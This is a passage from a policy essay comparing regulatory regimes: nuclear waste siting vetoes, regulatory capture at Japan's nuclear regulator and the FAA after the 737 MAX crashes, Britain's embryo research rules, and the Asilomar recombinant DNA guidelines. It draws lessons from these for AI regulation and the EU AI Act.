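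Even so, the right to refuse, unlike a consultation, gave the municipalities control over the decision as well as the process, in Thibaut and Walker's terms. A council could let the geologists in without fearing that it could no longer refuse, and SKB's departure from Storuman and Malå showed other councils that a refusal would count. The company also had to keep its hosts' goodwill for decades, because they could still back out. Sweden's law lets the government overrule a council if the repository is vital and no better place exists, but the government never had to use this power.

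A local veto doesn't always produce a host. The 1987 law that singled out Nevada also created a federal negotiator to find a volunteer state or tribe. Some local communities showed interest, but their governors blocked them, as Wyoming's did in 1992, and the office closed in 1995 without finding a site. After one canton's refusals, Switzerland abolished the cantonal veto in a 2003 law, leaving the final word to a possible national referendum. The Swiss waste agency has since chosen a site north of Zurich. If it opens without serious resistance, a local veto will look less necessary than the Nordic cases suggest.

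An AI law has no host town, so governments can't copy this approach directly. The nearest equivalent in the earlier cases is the 2015 directive that let EU governments keep GM crops off their own land, which quietened the dispute but gave up a common market in the crops. A state or country that could opt out of an AI law might have less reason to attack it, but AI services cross borders more easily than spent fuel.

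Canada's nuclear waste repository is now a test of whether consent given under one procedure lasts when the procedure changes. In June 2026 the federal government began considering the repository as a project of national interest, which would speed up its approval. yourkenora.ca's *Two groups have different feelings on DGR designation* reports that the campaign group We the Nuclear Free North called this a betrayal of public trust, because it fears losing the full public assessment, while the region's association of municipalities welcomed it. Dryden's council voted in October to oppose the fast track. According to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026), the council did not oppose the repository itself, so its vote is unusually good evidence that people object to the change in procedure.

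The courts have meanwhile become less helpful to the project's critics. On 16 October the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the approval of a different waste site, near Ottawa. It overturned a ruling that the nuclear regulator should have consulted Kebaowek First Nation under the United Nations standard of free, prior and informed consent. Eagle Lake's supporters had relied on the overturned ruling. The government is taking comments on the fast track until 15 January 2027, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment* (2026).

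## Regulators accused of capture in Japan and the United States

A town can consent to a reactor or a repository only if it trusts the regulator that vouches for its safety. Japan's nuclear regulator lost public trust in 2011, when three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost much of its public trust in 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Critics accused both agencies of being captured by the industries they regulated. Japan abolished its regulator, while the United States kept the FAA and changed the law.

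### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture whenever an industry does well out of a rule. They compare this to a murder inquiry. A son who quarrelled with his father days before the killing is a reasonable suspect, but nobody would convict him on the quarrel alone. They count the steering of a regulator towards the industry as capture only if it happens repeatedly and through the industry's own intent and action. To prove capture, an investigator needs:

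- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Investigators can argue about the public interest without settling what it is, so Carpenter suggested in an article for ProMarket that they could measure it by the statutes Congress has passed. Evidence of what the industry did is usually the hardest to find, and showing that it had a motive is not enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are more common. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, likewise calls capture "a rather undisciplined political idea".

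Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new regime. In "corrosive" capture, companies get rules loosened or left unenforced. Capture can also be cultural, when officials come to see the world as the industry does, but Carpenter and Moss want the same evidence for that as for any other kind.

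### The agency inside the ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was set up in 2001 as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the cooling systems failed. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

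Parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported on 5 July 2012. It called the accident man-made, blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and concluded that the power companies had captured their regulators. It had better evidence than NISA's place on an organisation chart:

- NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power, but NISA never made TEPCO act;
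- safety officials had earlier decided that power companies need not prepare for a long blackout, and asked the companies to write the justification;
- the companies' federation resisted new safety rules, which might have interrupted operations and helped people who were suing them.

The government's own inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, published its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) less than three weeks later. The summary also covers the regulators and how closely Japan followed international safety standards.

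In July 2011 power companies disclosed that NISA had asked them, several years before the Fukushima accident, to bring friendly residents to public meetings about nuclear fuel and have them ask prepared questions. The regulator had helped to rig meetings that were supposed to give the public a voice.

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, the public interest is easy to define here, since the law made NISA responsible for safety. The shift away from it is well documented, and so is the companies' lobbying. But the ministry wanted nuclear power for its own reasons, mainly because Japan imports nearly all its fuel, and might have gone easy on the companies without being lobbied. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe a similar finding about the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling. Some of the pressure to favour the industry came from voters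 and legislators.

Intent is also uncertain, because many people in the companies seem to have believed that the plants were safe. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, and the company told NISA only four days before the disaster. Japan's Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the acquittal of two former executives in March 2025 because it found that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, though a criminal court requires stronger proof than a historian would. On balance, the evidence for at least weak capture is strong, but it doesn't settle how much of the failure was due to the industry and how much to the ministry.

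### Building a regulator that people might believe

Japan abolished NISA because hardly anyone still trusted it, not because of the commission's verdict. The cabinet had decided in August 2011 to take safety regulation out of the ministry, and parliament passed the law creating a new regulator on 20 June 2012, two weeks before the commission reported.

The governing party had wanted an agency under the environment minister. The opposition, led by the Liberal Democratic Party, held out for a commission that ministers could not direct, and voted for the compromise. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened that September. Its independence rests on several arrangements:

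- The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament.
- It is attached to the environment ministry, which does not promote nuclear power.
- Its staff are not supposed to return to the ministries that do.
- It streams its meetings online.

The authority also gained the power to apply new safety standards to old reactors, a power NISA had lacked. In 2014 it absorbed a body of technical specialists to depend less on the companies for expertise.

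The Liberal Democrats, who favour nuclear power, kept the authority when they returned to government in December 2012, so it passed an early test of durability. The authority has also denied nuclear companies things they badly wanted. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and it did not lift the ban until the end of 2023. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because an active fault might run beneath it.

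However, a 2023 law loosened one of the main post-Fukushima rules. The 2012 reforms had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with a single extension of up to 20. The new law left decisions on operating life to the industry ministry and allowed companies to exclude years when a reactor was shut down. The commissioners approved the new arrangement by four votes to one. The dissenter, a geologist, objected that neither new scientific findings nor safety justified the change. Officials from the authority's secretariat had also met the ministry's staff privately before the commissioners discussed it, the kind of contact the 2012 reforms were supposed to end.

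Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and 15 had restarted under the new rules by early 2026. The fifteenth, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, was TEPCO's first restart since the accident. Restarts are a poor measure of trust in the regulator, because they also depend on the cost of safety work, lawsuits and the agreement of local politicians. But courts have several times halted reactors that the regulator had approved, and in practice a governor's consent still matters more than the regulator's approval.

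In February 2023 a poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found 51 per cent in favour of restarts and 42 per cent against, the first majority in its polls since the accident. Electricity had become much more expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the result may reflect concern about bills more than confidence in the regulator. In Niigata, the prefecture where Kashiwazaki-Kariwa stands, an official survey in October 2025 found that about 60 per cent of residents did not think the conditions for a restart had been met, and nearly 70 per cent were worried about TEPCO running the plant. Residents gave these answers after thirteen years of a stricter regulator, but the answers mostly concern TEPCO, and people can trust an inspector while distrusting the company it inspects.

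Outsiders have continued to study the subject. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) followed up a private inquiry from the time of the accident and examined what had become of its lessons.

### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA must certify the design of every new American airliner. It has delegated part of this work to industry for more than 50 years because manufacturers know their products better than officials can. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, describes the certification system at the time.

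The FAA authorized Boeing to run a unit of its own employees, called authorized representatives, who checked compliance on the government's behalf. Boeing had to show that each part of the design met the rules. FAA engineers judged the evidence for some items, and Boeing representatives judged it for the rest. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep new or critical ones, then review the representatives' work according to risk before issuing the certificate.

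For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. The increase could partly reflect growing familiarity with the design, and a count of tasks gives a cabin fitting the same weight as a flight control. The staffing is more worrying, because the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, for about 1,500 Boeing representatives, or more than 60 per engineer.

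One new feature was software known as MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and 157 people died.

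### What the investigators found

The House committee blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. The committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the representatives reported "undue pressure". Several representatives raised safety problems inside Boeing but did not report them to the FAA, since no rule required them to. According to Business Jet Traveler, a trade magazine, the committee also found that Boeing had withheld information about how slowly pilots might respond to MCAS. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken about ten.

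Other evidence was that senior FAA managers had twice overruled their own specialists in ways that suited Boeing, once on protecting the MAX's rudder cable and once on protecting another Boeing aircraft, the 787, from lightning.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general had criticised the delegation programme in 2011. A month before the MAX's approval, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned that a company facing large financial incentives could not be relied on to judge itself correctly every time. The unions were right about the risk, though they also had jobs at stake in the reorganisation they opposed.

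Boeing had certified the MAX as a variant of a design from 1967 rather than as an entirely new aircraft. A special committee appointed by the transport secretary reported that, according to the experts it had interviewed, certifying the MAX as new would not have made it safer. But the House committee and a Boeing engineer who wrote to the Senate thought that a full certification might have exposed the danger.

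These findings meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture less clearly than the committee's language implies. Congress had authorised delegation and repeatedly encouraged the FAA to use more of it, so if statutes define the public interest, delegation was part of it. Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation approved by elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency acting alone.

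Deception also complicates the case. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Officials who would have acted on the truth were not serving the company, even if they were careless to rely on what it told them. The decisions on the rudder cable and the lightning protection are better evidence of capture, because FAA managers had heard their specialists' objections and sided with Boeing anyway. Those two decisions show deference, but it would take more evidence to show that the FAA consistently favored Boeing and that Boeing's own actions caused this.

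The committee's evidence on perceived capture is much firmer and comes from inside the FAA. In a contractor's survey drafted in February 2020, 56 per cent of staff in the certification service thought that there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety, and 54 per cent thought that the FAA was delegating inappropriately.

### Other countries stop following the FAA

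Regulators elsewhere had usually accepted the FAA's judgement of American aircraft with little checking of their own, but that changed within a day of the second crash. On 11 March 2019 the FAA publicly declared the MAX airworthy, while China was already grounding it.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
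| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The European and Canadian regulators ran their own reviews and test flights instead of adopting the FAA's conclusion, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. Trade tensions probably lengthened China's delay. Europe and Canada had no such dispute with Washington in early 2021, and their caution cost their airlines money, so their reviews are better evidence that the FAA had lost authority among its peers.

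American politicians also asked for a more open procedure. In an October letter, DeFazio and Larsen (2020), the Democrats who had led the House investigation, urged the FAA to publish the design changes, the revised pilot procedures and the data behind any decision to let the MAX fly again.

### The 2020 law and what followed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act with support from both parties. It kept delegation but changed its terms:

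- manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them;
- the FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf;
- the FAA can fine a company whose managers interfere with those employees;
- before delegating work on a critical new feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

The law also barred the FAA from approving airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying the smallest and largest versions of the MAX by then, and the 737's old cockpit did not qualify. Congress waived the deadline for both, over the objections of some of the victims' families. In exchange, it required two safety improvements across the whole MAX fleet, on a timetable starting when the FAA approved the MAX 10. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the approval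 came on 20 October 2026 and triggered the new requirements. The industry won a concession, but the retrofit makes it hard to say that the amendment gutted the law.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back another job it had let Boeing do, certifying that each finished aircraft is airworthy. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, recounts that the FAA took over these checks for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight, because workers had left out the bolts that held it. Federal inspectors, not Boeing, were issuing the certificates when that aircraft was built, but an inspector can't see behind the cabin wall of a finished aircraft.

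A month later, an expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported that Boeing's organisation still left room for retaliation against employees who acted for the FAA. The FAA also capped MAX production at 38 a month.

From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing did the final checks in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing. By then the production cap had risen to 47. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said inspectors could now spend more time finding defects earlier in production. That reasoning is sound if the inspectors really do move to the factory floor. However, the comparison is weakened by the fact that Boeing's staff knew throughout that the FAA was checking their work every other week.

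### Why Japan started again and America did not

NISA's worst flaw was its place in the ministry that promoted nuclear power. New rules inside the agency could not have fixed that. The FAA had a similar conflict until 1996, when Congress removed the promotion of aviation from its main duties. The FAA also runs air traffic control, and US airlines carried billions of passengers between 2010 and 2018 with one passenger death. Politicians who wanted to abolish it would have had to explain what was wrong with the rest of its work.

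The two countries also differed in how much of the harm happened at home. The Fukushima accident forced whole Japanese towns to evacuate, while both 737 MAX crashes happened outside the United States, and eight of the 157 people killed in the Ethiopian crash were American. Congress might have passed a harsher law if one of the crashes had happened in the United States.

The strength of the capture explains the difference less well. Moss and Carpenter would abolish or replace an agency only in cases of strong capture, and even NISA's regulation was probably better than none. Japan replaced NISA because the public would not have believed a reformed NISA, even if it had improved. Perceived capture therefore had an effect separate from that of actual capture. It affected the FAA too, although foreign regulators responded to it more than American voters did.

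### Rules that depend on the industry's knowledge

Neither ending removed the regulators' dependence on the companies. The Japanese authority is far more independent than NISA, but it still judges reactors largely from data that the companies supply. The company behind the rejected Tsuruga reactor had rewritten geological records in its application. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data in a way that understated the danger at its Hamaoka plant, and the authority, which had received a tip-off, suspended its review. The authority's independence made it willing to punish this, but did not help it detect the problem from the application alone.

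Nolan McCarty, as summarised by Moss and Carpenter, argues that the alternatives to relying on industry may be worse. If only the industry understands an activity, a government that refuses its help must either ban the activity or leave it unregulated. Reliance on industry is therefore not by itself evidence of capture.

It does affect how the rules fail. Delegation saves the regulator money and suits the companies, so nobody powerful has a reason to attack it, and the American version lasted for half a century. Its long life was weak evidence of legitimacy, because few passengers knew the system existed until the fatal crashes. In the experiments on lopsided consultations, people disliked business dominance as soon as they heard of it.

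AI regulators will depend on developers at least as heavily, and the EU has already left private bodies to draft the technical standards for its AI law. The aviation record suggests that a duty to report problems to the government is one of the most important safeguards. Boeing's representatives knew about several of the problems but the FAA did not, because the representatives answered to Boeing and had no duty to tell the government until the 2020 law created one. That duty may work less well for AI, because a crashed aircraft leaves wreckage and flight recorders, while a regulator may have nothing to investigate if a developer keeps quiet about a model's failure.

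## Two biotechnology regimes that lasted

Biologists, like aircraft makers, know their work better than the officials who regulate them do. Britain and the United States handled this problem in opposite ways. Britain asked a committee of mostly non-scientists to propose rules for research on human embryos, and Parliament debated them for six years. In the United States, molecular biologists drafted the first rules for genetic engineering themselves, at a meeting that few outsiders attended. The British rules have been law since 1990, and the American ones have applied since 1976.

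### The Warnock committee

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory dish, was born in England in July 1978. IVF also gave scientists live human embryos to study. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on what the law should allow. The Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984) had 16 members. Six were doctors, and one, Anne McLaren, ran an embryology laboratory. The other nine included a theologian, two social workers, a solicitor and the vice-president of an immigrants' advice service.

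The committee took evidence from churches, medical bodies and campaign groups, and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. It regretted that it had not heard from a wider range of minority groups. GM Nation? drew far more responses but had little influence, so the number of people consulted is a poor guide to whether the result will last.

### Why fourteen days

The committee found no biological fact that settled how long scientists should be allowed to keep an embryo alive, because each stage of development depends on the one before. It still wanted a precise limit, mainly to calm public anxiety, and the evidence it received suggested several possible limits.

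| Limit after fertilisation | Who favoured it | What happens at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| No research at all | Three committee members and many who gave evidence | Fertilisation creates a potential person |
| About 6 days | Some groups | The embryo starts to attach to the womb |
| About 11 to 13 days | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians | The embryo has finished attaching |
| 14 days | British Medical Association, and the committee itself | The primitive streak is about to form |
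| 17 days | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists | The nervous system starts to develop |
| 22 to 23 days, less a safety margin | People concerned only with whether the embryo could suffer | The tube that becomes the spinal cord starts to close |

The primitive streak is a ridge of cells that appears at about day 15. One embryo can form two streaks and become identical twins, but this cannot happen after that stage. The committee therefore treated the streak as the start of an individual's development and set the limit just before it. Warnock later gave a more practical reason, quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*: "everyone can count up to 14". According to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, an American government report had already proposed 14 days in 1979, but the proposal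 never became US law.

Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. The recommendation to allow research on any IVF embryo, whatever its origin, therefore had a majority of nine to seven.

The committee also proposed a licensing authority, independent of government, to approve each research project and inspect the laboratories. Scientists and doctors would hold a significant share of the seats, but the chair had to be a lay person, and lay members had to be well represented so that the public would trust the authority to resist special interests. The authority would report to Parliament every year and have no part in funding research.

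### Six years of argument

Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the first debates, in autumn 1984, opposed embryo research. In February 1985 the MP Enoch Powell's bill to ban it won a Commons vote by 238 to 66, but the bill's opponents later used up the time available for it.

*The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) describes how scientists responded. Researchers at Cambridge lobbied MPs and wrote to newspapers, and in November 1985 the campaign became a formal group called Progress. The Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' college set up a voluntary licensing body, which followed the Warnock guidelines before there was any law. The campaigners increasingly emphasised that research could lead to a way to test embryos for genetic disease before transferring them to the womb. In a 1985 poll, support for embryo research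 rose from 32 to 51 per cent when interviewers asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases.

When the Commons voted in April 1990, a London team had just announced the first pregnancies after such a test. The government stayed neutral. It had drafted its bill with two alternative clauses, one allowing research and one banning it, and gave MPs a free vote. In the debate, the health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, pointed out that scientists could still legally attempt human clones or animal hybrids, and that only their voluntary guidelines stopped them. MPs voted 362 to 189 to keep the clause allowing research.

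Between 1985 and 1990, supporters gained 296 votes while opponents lost only 49, so the change was not simply a matter of MPs switching sides. Many more MPs took part in 1990, and there had been a general election in between. Some MPs probably did change their minds, but more likely because of the promise of preventing disease than because they admired the committee's procedure, since the hostile debates came straight after the committee reported. The poll supports this, because the interviewers changed the benefits on offer and kept the procedure the same.

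The open argument may still have helped the law to last. Opponents had six years to make their case and a real chance of winning, but they lost a free vote on a clearly worded choice. They could hardly complain that Parliament had not been asked, whereas Nevadans could complain about how Congress chose Yucca Mountain. However, nobody seems to have surveyed the losing side about whether the process was fair, and groups that regard embryos as people have kept campaigning against the research.

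### How the British rules have lasted

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began licensing in 1991. Its chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and doctors, researchers and others involved in the work must make up fewer than half of the other members. Anyone who keeps an embryo past 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes first, can go to prison for up to ten years.

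Parliament has changed the Act several times without moving the limit:

- Regulations that MPs approved in December 2000 added research into embryo development and serious disease to the permitted purposes, which had centred on infertility, contraception and inherited disorders.
- The 2008 Act allowed scientists to create embryos that mix human and animal material, under licence.
- Regulations in 2015 allowed IVF with a donor's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, to prevent some inherited diseases.

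The HFEA also survived an attempt to abolish it. In 2010 a new government planned to hand its work to other bodies, but after a consultation in which most respondents objected, ministers announced in 2013 that they would keep the HFEA. Its survival is better evidence of durability than the law's age, because the government had a cheaper alternative and decided against it.

The 14-day limit itself was much easier to maintain. Greely (2022) explains in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that for most of the rule's history, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than about seven days. A law that bans something impossible doesn't constrain researchers, so its survival is weak evidence of how legitimate they thought it was. In 2016, two teams announced that they had kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and calls to extend the limit soon followed.

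In 2024 the HFEA itself recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies the ethics of medicine and biology, proposed 30 days. Under its proposal, researchers going beyond 14 days would have to justify a time limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it. Three of Warnock's colleagues had predicted in 1984 that pressure would erode the limit. Four decades later, it is still 14 days and will remain so unless Parliament changes it.

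The Nuffield review made more effort to consult the public than the 1982 committee did. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025), a page on the public dialogue held for the review, reports that 129 people from 21 community groups took part in discussions, and that about 100 others, broadly reflecting the population, met six times. Most of those 100 wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it. The Council can fairly claim public support for a limit, but the dialogue did not endorse 30 days, and the organisers did not ask anyone to vote on the options.

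Critics have attacked the procedure as well as the proposal. Right To Life UK, a group opposed to abortion and embryo research, accused the HFEA of ignoring overwhelming opposition to parts of its earlier plans for changing the law. As with GM Nation?, the people who chose to respond may not represent the wider public. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, makes a stronger criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She argues that the public hears about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who stand to gain most from it. Even a careful dialogue can't correct for this unless participants also hear from sceptical experts. The same page cites a 2025 survey in which only 12 per cent of respondents felt that the public was involved in decisions about science and technology. If that figure is accurate, decades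 of well-regarded embryo regulation have not convinced many people that they have a say in science.

### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined together from different sources, such as a frog and a bacterium. American scientists developed a practical method for making it in 1973. They often used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

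In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Nearly all were scientists, mostly molecular biologists. The rest included a few lawyers and some journalists, who had agreed not to publish until the meeting ended. The organisers limited discussion to laboratory safety, excluding biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. On the last evening the lawyers explained that researchers and universities could face lawsuits if someone fell ill, which sobered an audience that had been arguing about academic freedom. The next day a large majority voted to let most work continue under precautions matched to its estimated risk.

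The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory:

| Level | Main requirements in 1976 |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Limited access, warning signs, and safety cabinets for work that produces a lot of airborne droplets |
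| P3 | Air flowing inwards from the corridor, controlled entry, and safety cabinets for most work |
| P4 | An isolated unit with airlocks, showers, sealed cabinets and filtered exhaust |

Biological containment, graded from EK1 to EK3, relied on bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain until no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required the same limit, confirmed by tests in animals or people. Experimenters could use stricter physical containment with weaker biological containment, or the reverse. For example, putting monkey DNA into *E. coli* required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The guidelines banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

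### Eight residents of Cambridge

Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory brought the issue of recombinant DNA research to Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council, led by Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing critic of the university, asked for a pause in P3 and P4 work. It then set up a review board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. The members included a nun who was also a nurse, a former mayor who ran a heating oil business, a doctor, an engineer and a social worker.

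The board spent more than 100 hours hearing scientists on both sides and discussing their testimony. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions, such as a city biosafety committee and more testing of the bacteria. The council made this law in February, and the pause ended.

Residents with no stake in the research had therefore reached much the same answer as the scientists at Asilomar. The research would have gone ahead without the board, but the board meant that residents as well as scientists had agreed to it. Companies as well as universities had to obey the city's rules, and Cambridge later became one of the largest centres of biotechnology in the world. Its universities would have attracted companies anyway, so the board doesn't fully explain this growth, but its clear rules evidently did not keep companies away.

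### What remains of the American rules

NIH soon began to relax the guidelines. Specialists on gut infections concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested the risk directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. NIH lowered many of the requirements at the start of 1979. A year later it lowered the containment required for most work with the standard strain to P1, and in 1981 it exempted most of that work from the guidelines. In 1982 its advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the remaining rules voluntary.

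The regime looks less durable if measured by its duties, which shrank drastically within five years, than by its structure, which has survived. But the aim was to match precautions to risk, and the Asilomar scientists had intended to lower them after reassuring tests. The guidelines still apply to institutions that receive NIH money for this research, the four physical levels continue under the name "biosafety levels", and each institution needs a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside. In 2024 NIH extended the rules to cover gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, and since June 2025 the committees have had to publish their minutes. The national advisory committee stopped reviewing gene therapy trials in 2019 and now advises on new technologies more generally.

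### A closed process that few people watched

Critics objected to the American process from the start. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, told the Asilomar conference that people who stood to gain from the research should not judge it. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the conference, and one of its inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. The conference agenda left out questions about who would profit and how the technique would affect universities.

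It also left out weapons, which proved the most serious omission. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, yet it ran a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. American laboratory rules could not have stopped that, but discussing weapons at the conference might have alerted governments earlier.

The American case is therefore a serious problem for the claim that fair procedures make rules last. The process was narrow, critics called it unfair at the time, and the rules are now 50 years old. One likely explanation is that the feared harm never came. No epidemic escaped from a recombinant DNA laboratory, and the first well-known product, human insulin, plainly helped people with diabetes. Another is that the public paid little attention once the controversy of the 1970s faded. In a 1986 survey for Congress's Office of Technology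 Assessment, only about one American in five had heard of any dangers from genetically engineered products. Europeans later rejected GM crops, which were made with the same technique, once they had entered their food.

The system ran into trouble when experiments moved outdoors. In 1984 a federal judge stopped the first planned release of a genetically altered bacterium, which was meant to protect potato plants from frost, because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. An appeals court largely agreed, and the first field trials were delayed until 1987. Critics had found little to attack in the laboratory rules, but NIH's flawed procedure let them stop an outdoor experiment.

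The American process also gave the scientists it regulated more say than it gave the public. Scientists wrote the first draft, sat on the advisory committee and could ask for changes. That may have helped compliance, but not all of them were satisfied. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the precautions were a mistake.

### Money, liability and the threat of a law

A simpler explanation for compliance is that NIH paid for the research and could withdraw a university's grants, which few biology departments could manage without. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without permission, NIH took away some of his funding, and other researchers would have noticed.

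But grants can't explain why drug companies generally followed the guidelines, which did not bind them, and sent their plans to NIH for review. Companies had reason to comply because they could expect lawsuits if something went wrong. Congress also considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 without passing any, and following the guidelines was an easy way for companies to show that no law was needed.

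British scientists were in a similar position between 1985 and 1990. Their voluntary licensing body had no legal powers, and Powell's bill had shown that Parliament might ban the research. In both countries, fear of harsher restrictions probably did more to secure compliance than fair procedure did, although fairness may have made the rules easier to accept afterwards.

Funding conditions also worked badly when researchers were in a hurry or had a reason to keep quiet. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. After a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH asked for reports of serious harm from trials using the same type of virus. Researchers sent in 691 reports, only 39 of which they had submitted when the rules required. Most of these trials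 had industry funding or commercial prospects, and NIH had rarely checked whether researchers were complying.

A government regulating AI through grants would have less power than NIH had in 1976. The largest developers get their money from investors and customers, so a threat to withdraw research funding would mainly affect universities. Lawsuits and possible legislation would still matter to companies, as they did to drug makers, but a company that expects no legislation has less reason to follow voluntary rules.

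## The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The European Union regulates AI by law rather than through grants or voluntary rules. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people for their social behaviour, and imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which either have certain listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or helping the police, or control the safety of a product such as a machine or a toy. Companies were due to meet these duties from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products. An amendment that came into force six days before the first deadline postponed both.

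### Six years of drafting

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI, and industry had the largest share of the seats. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in a newspaper in 2019 that the final text had lost its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger wanted to rule out social scoring, among other uses. The Act later banned it, so industry's strength in the expert group did not determine the content of the law.

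In February 2020 the Commission published a policy paper and took comments until June. It counted 1,215 responses:

| Respondents | Responses |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 406 |
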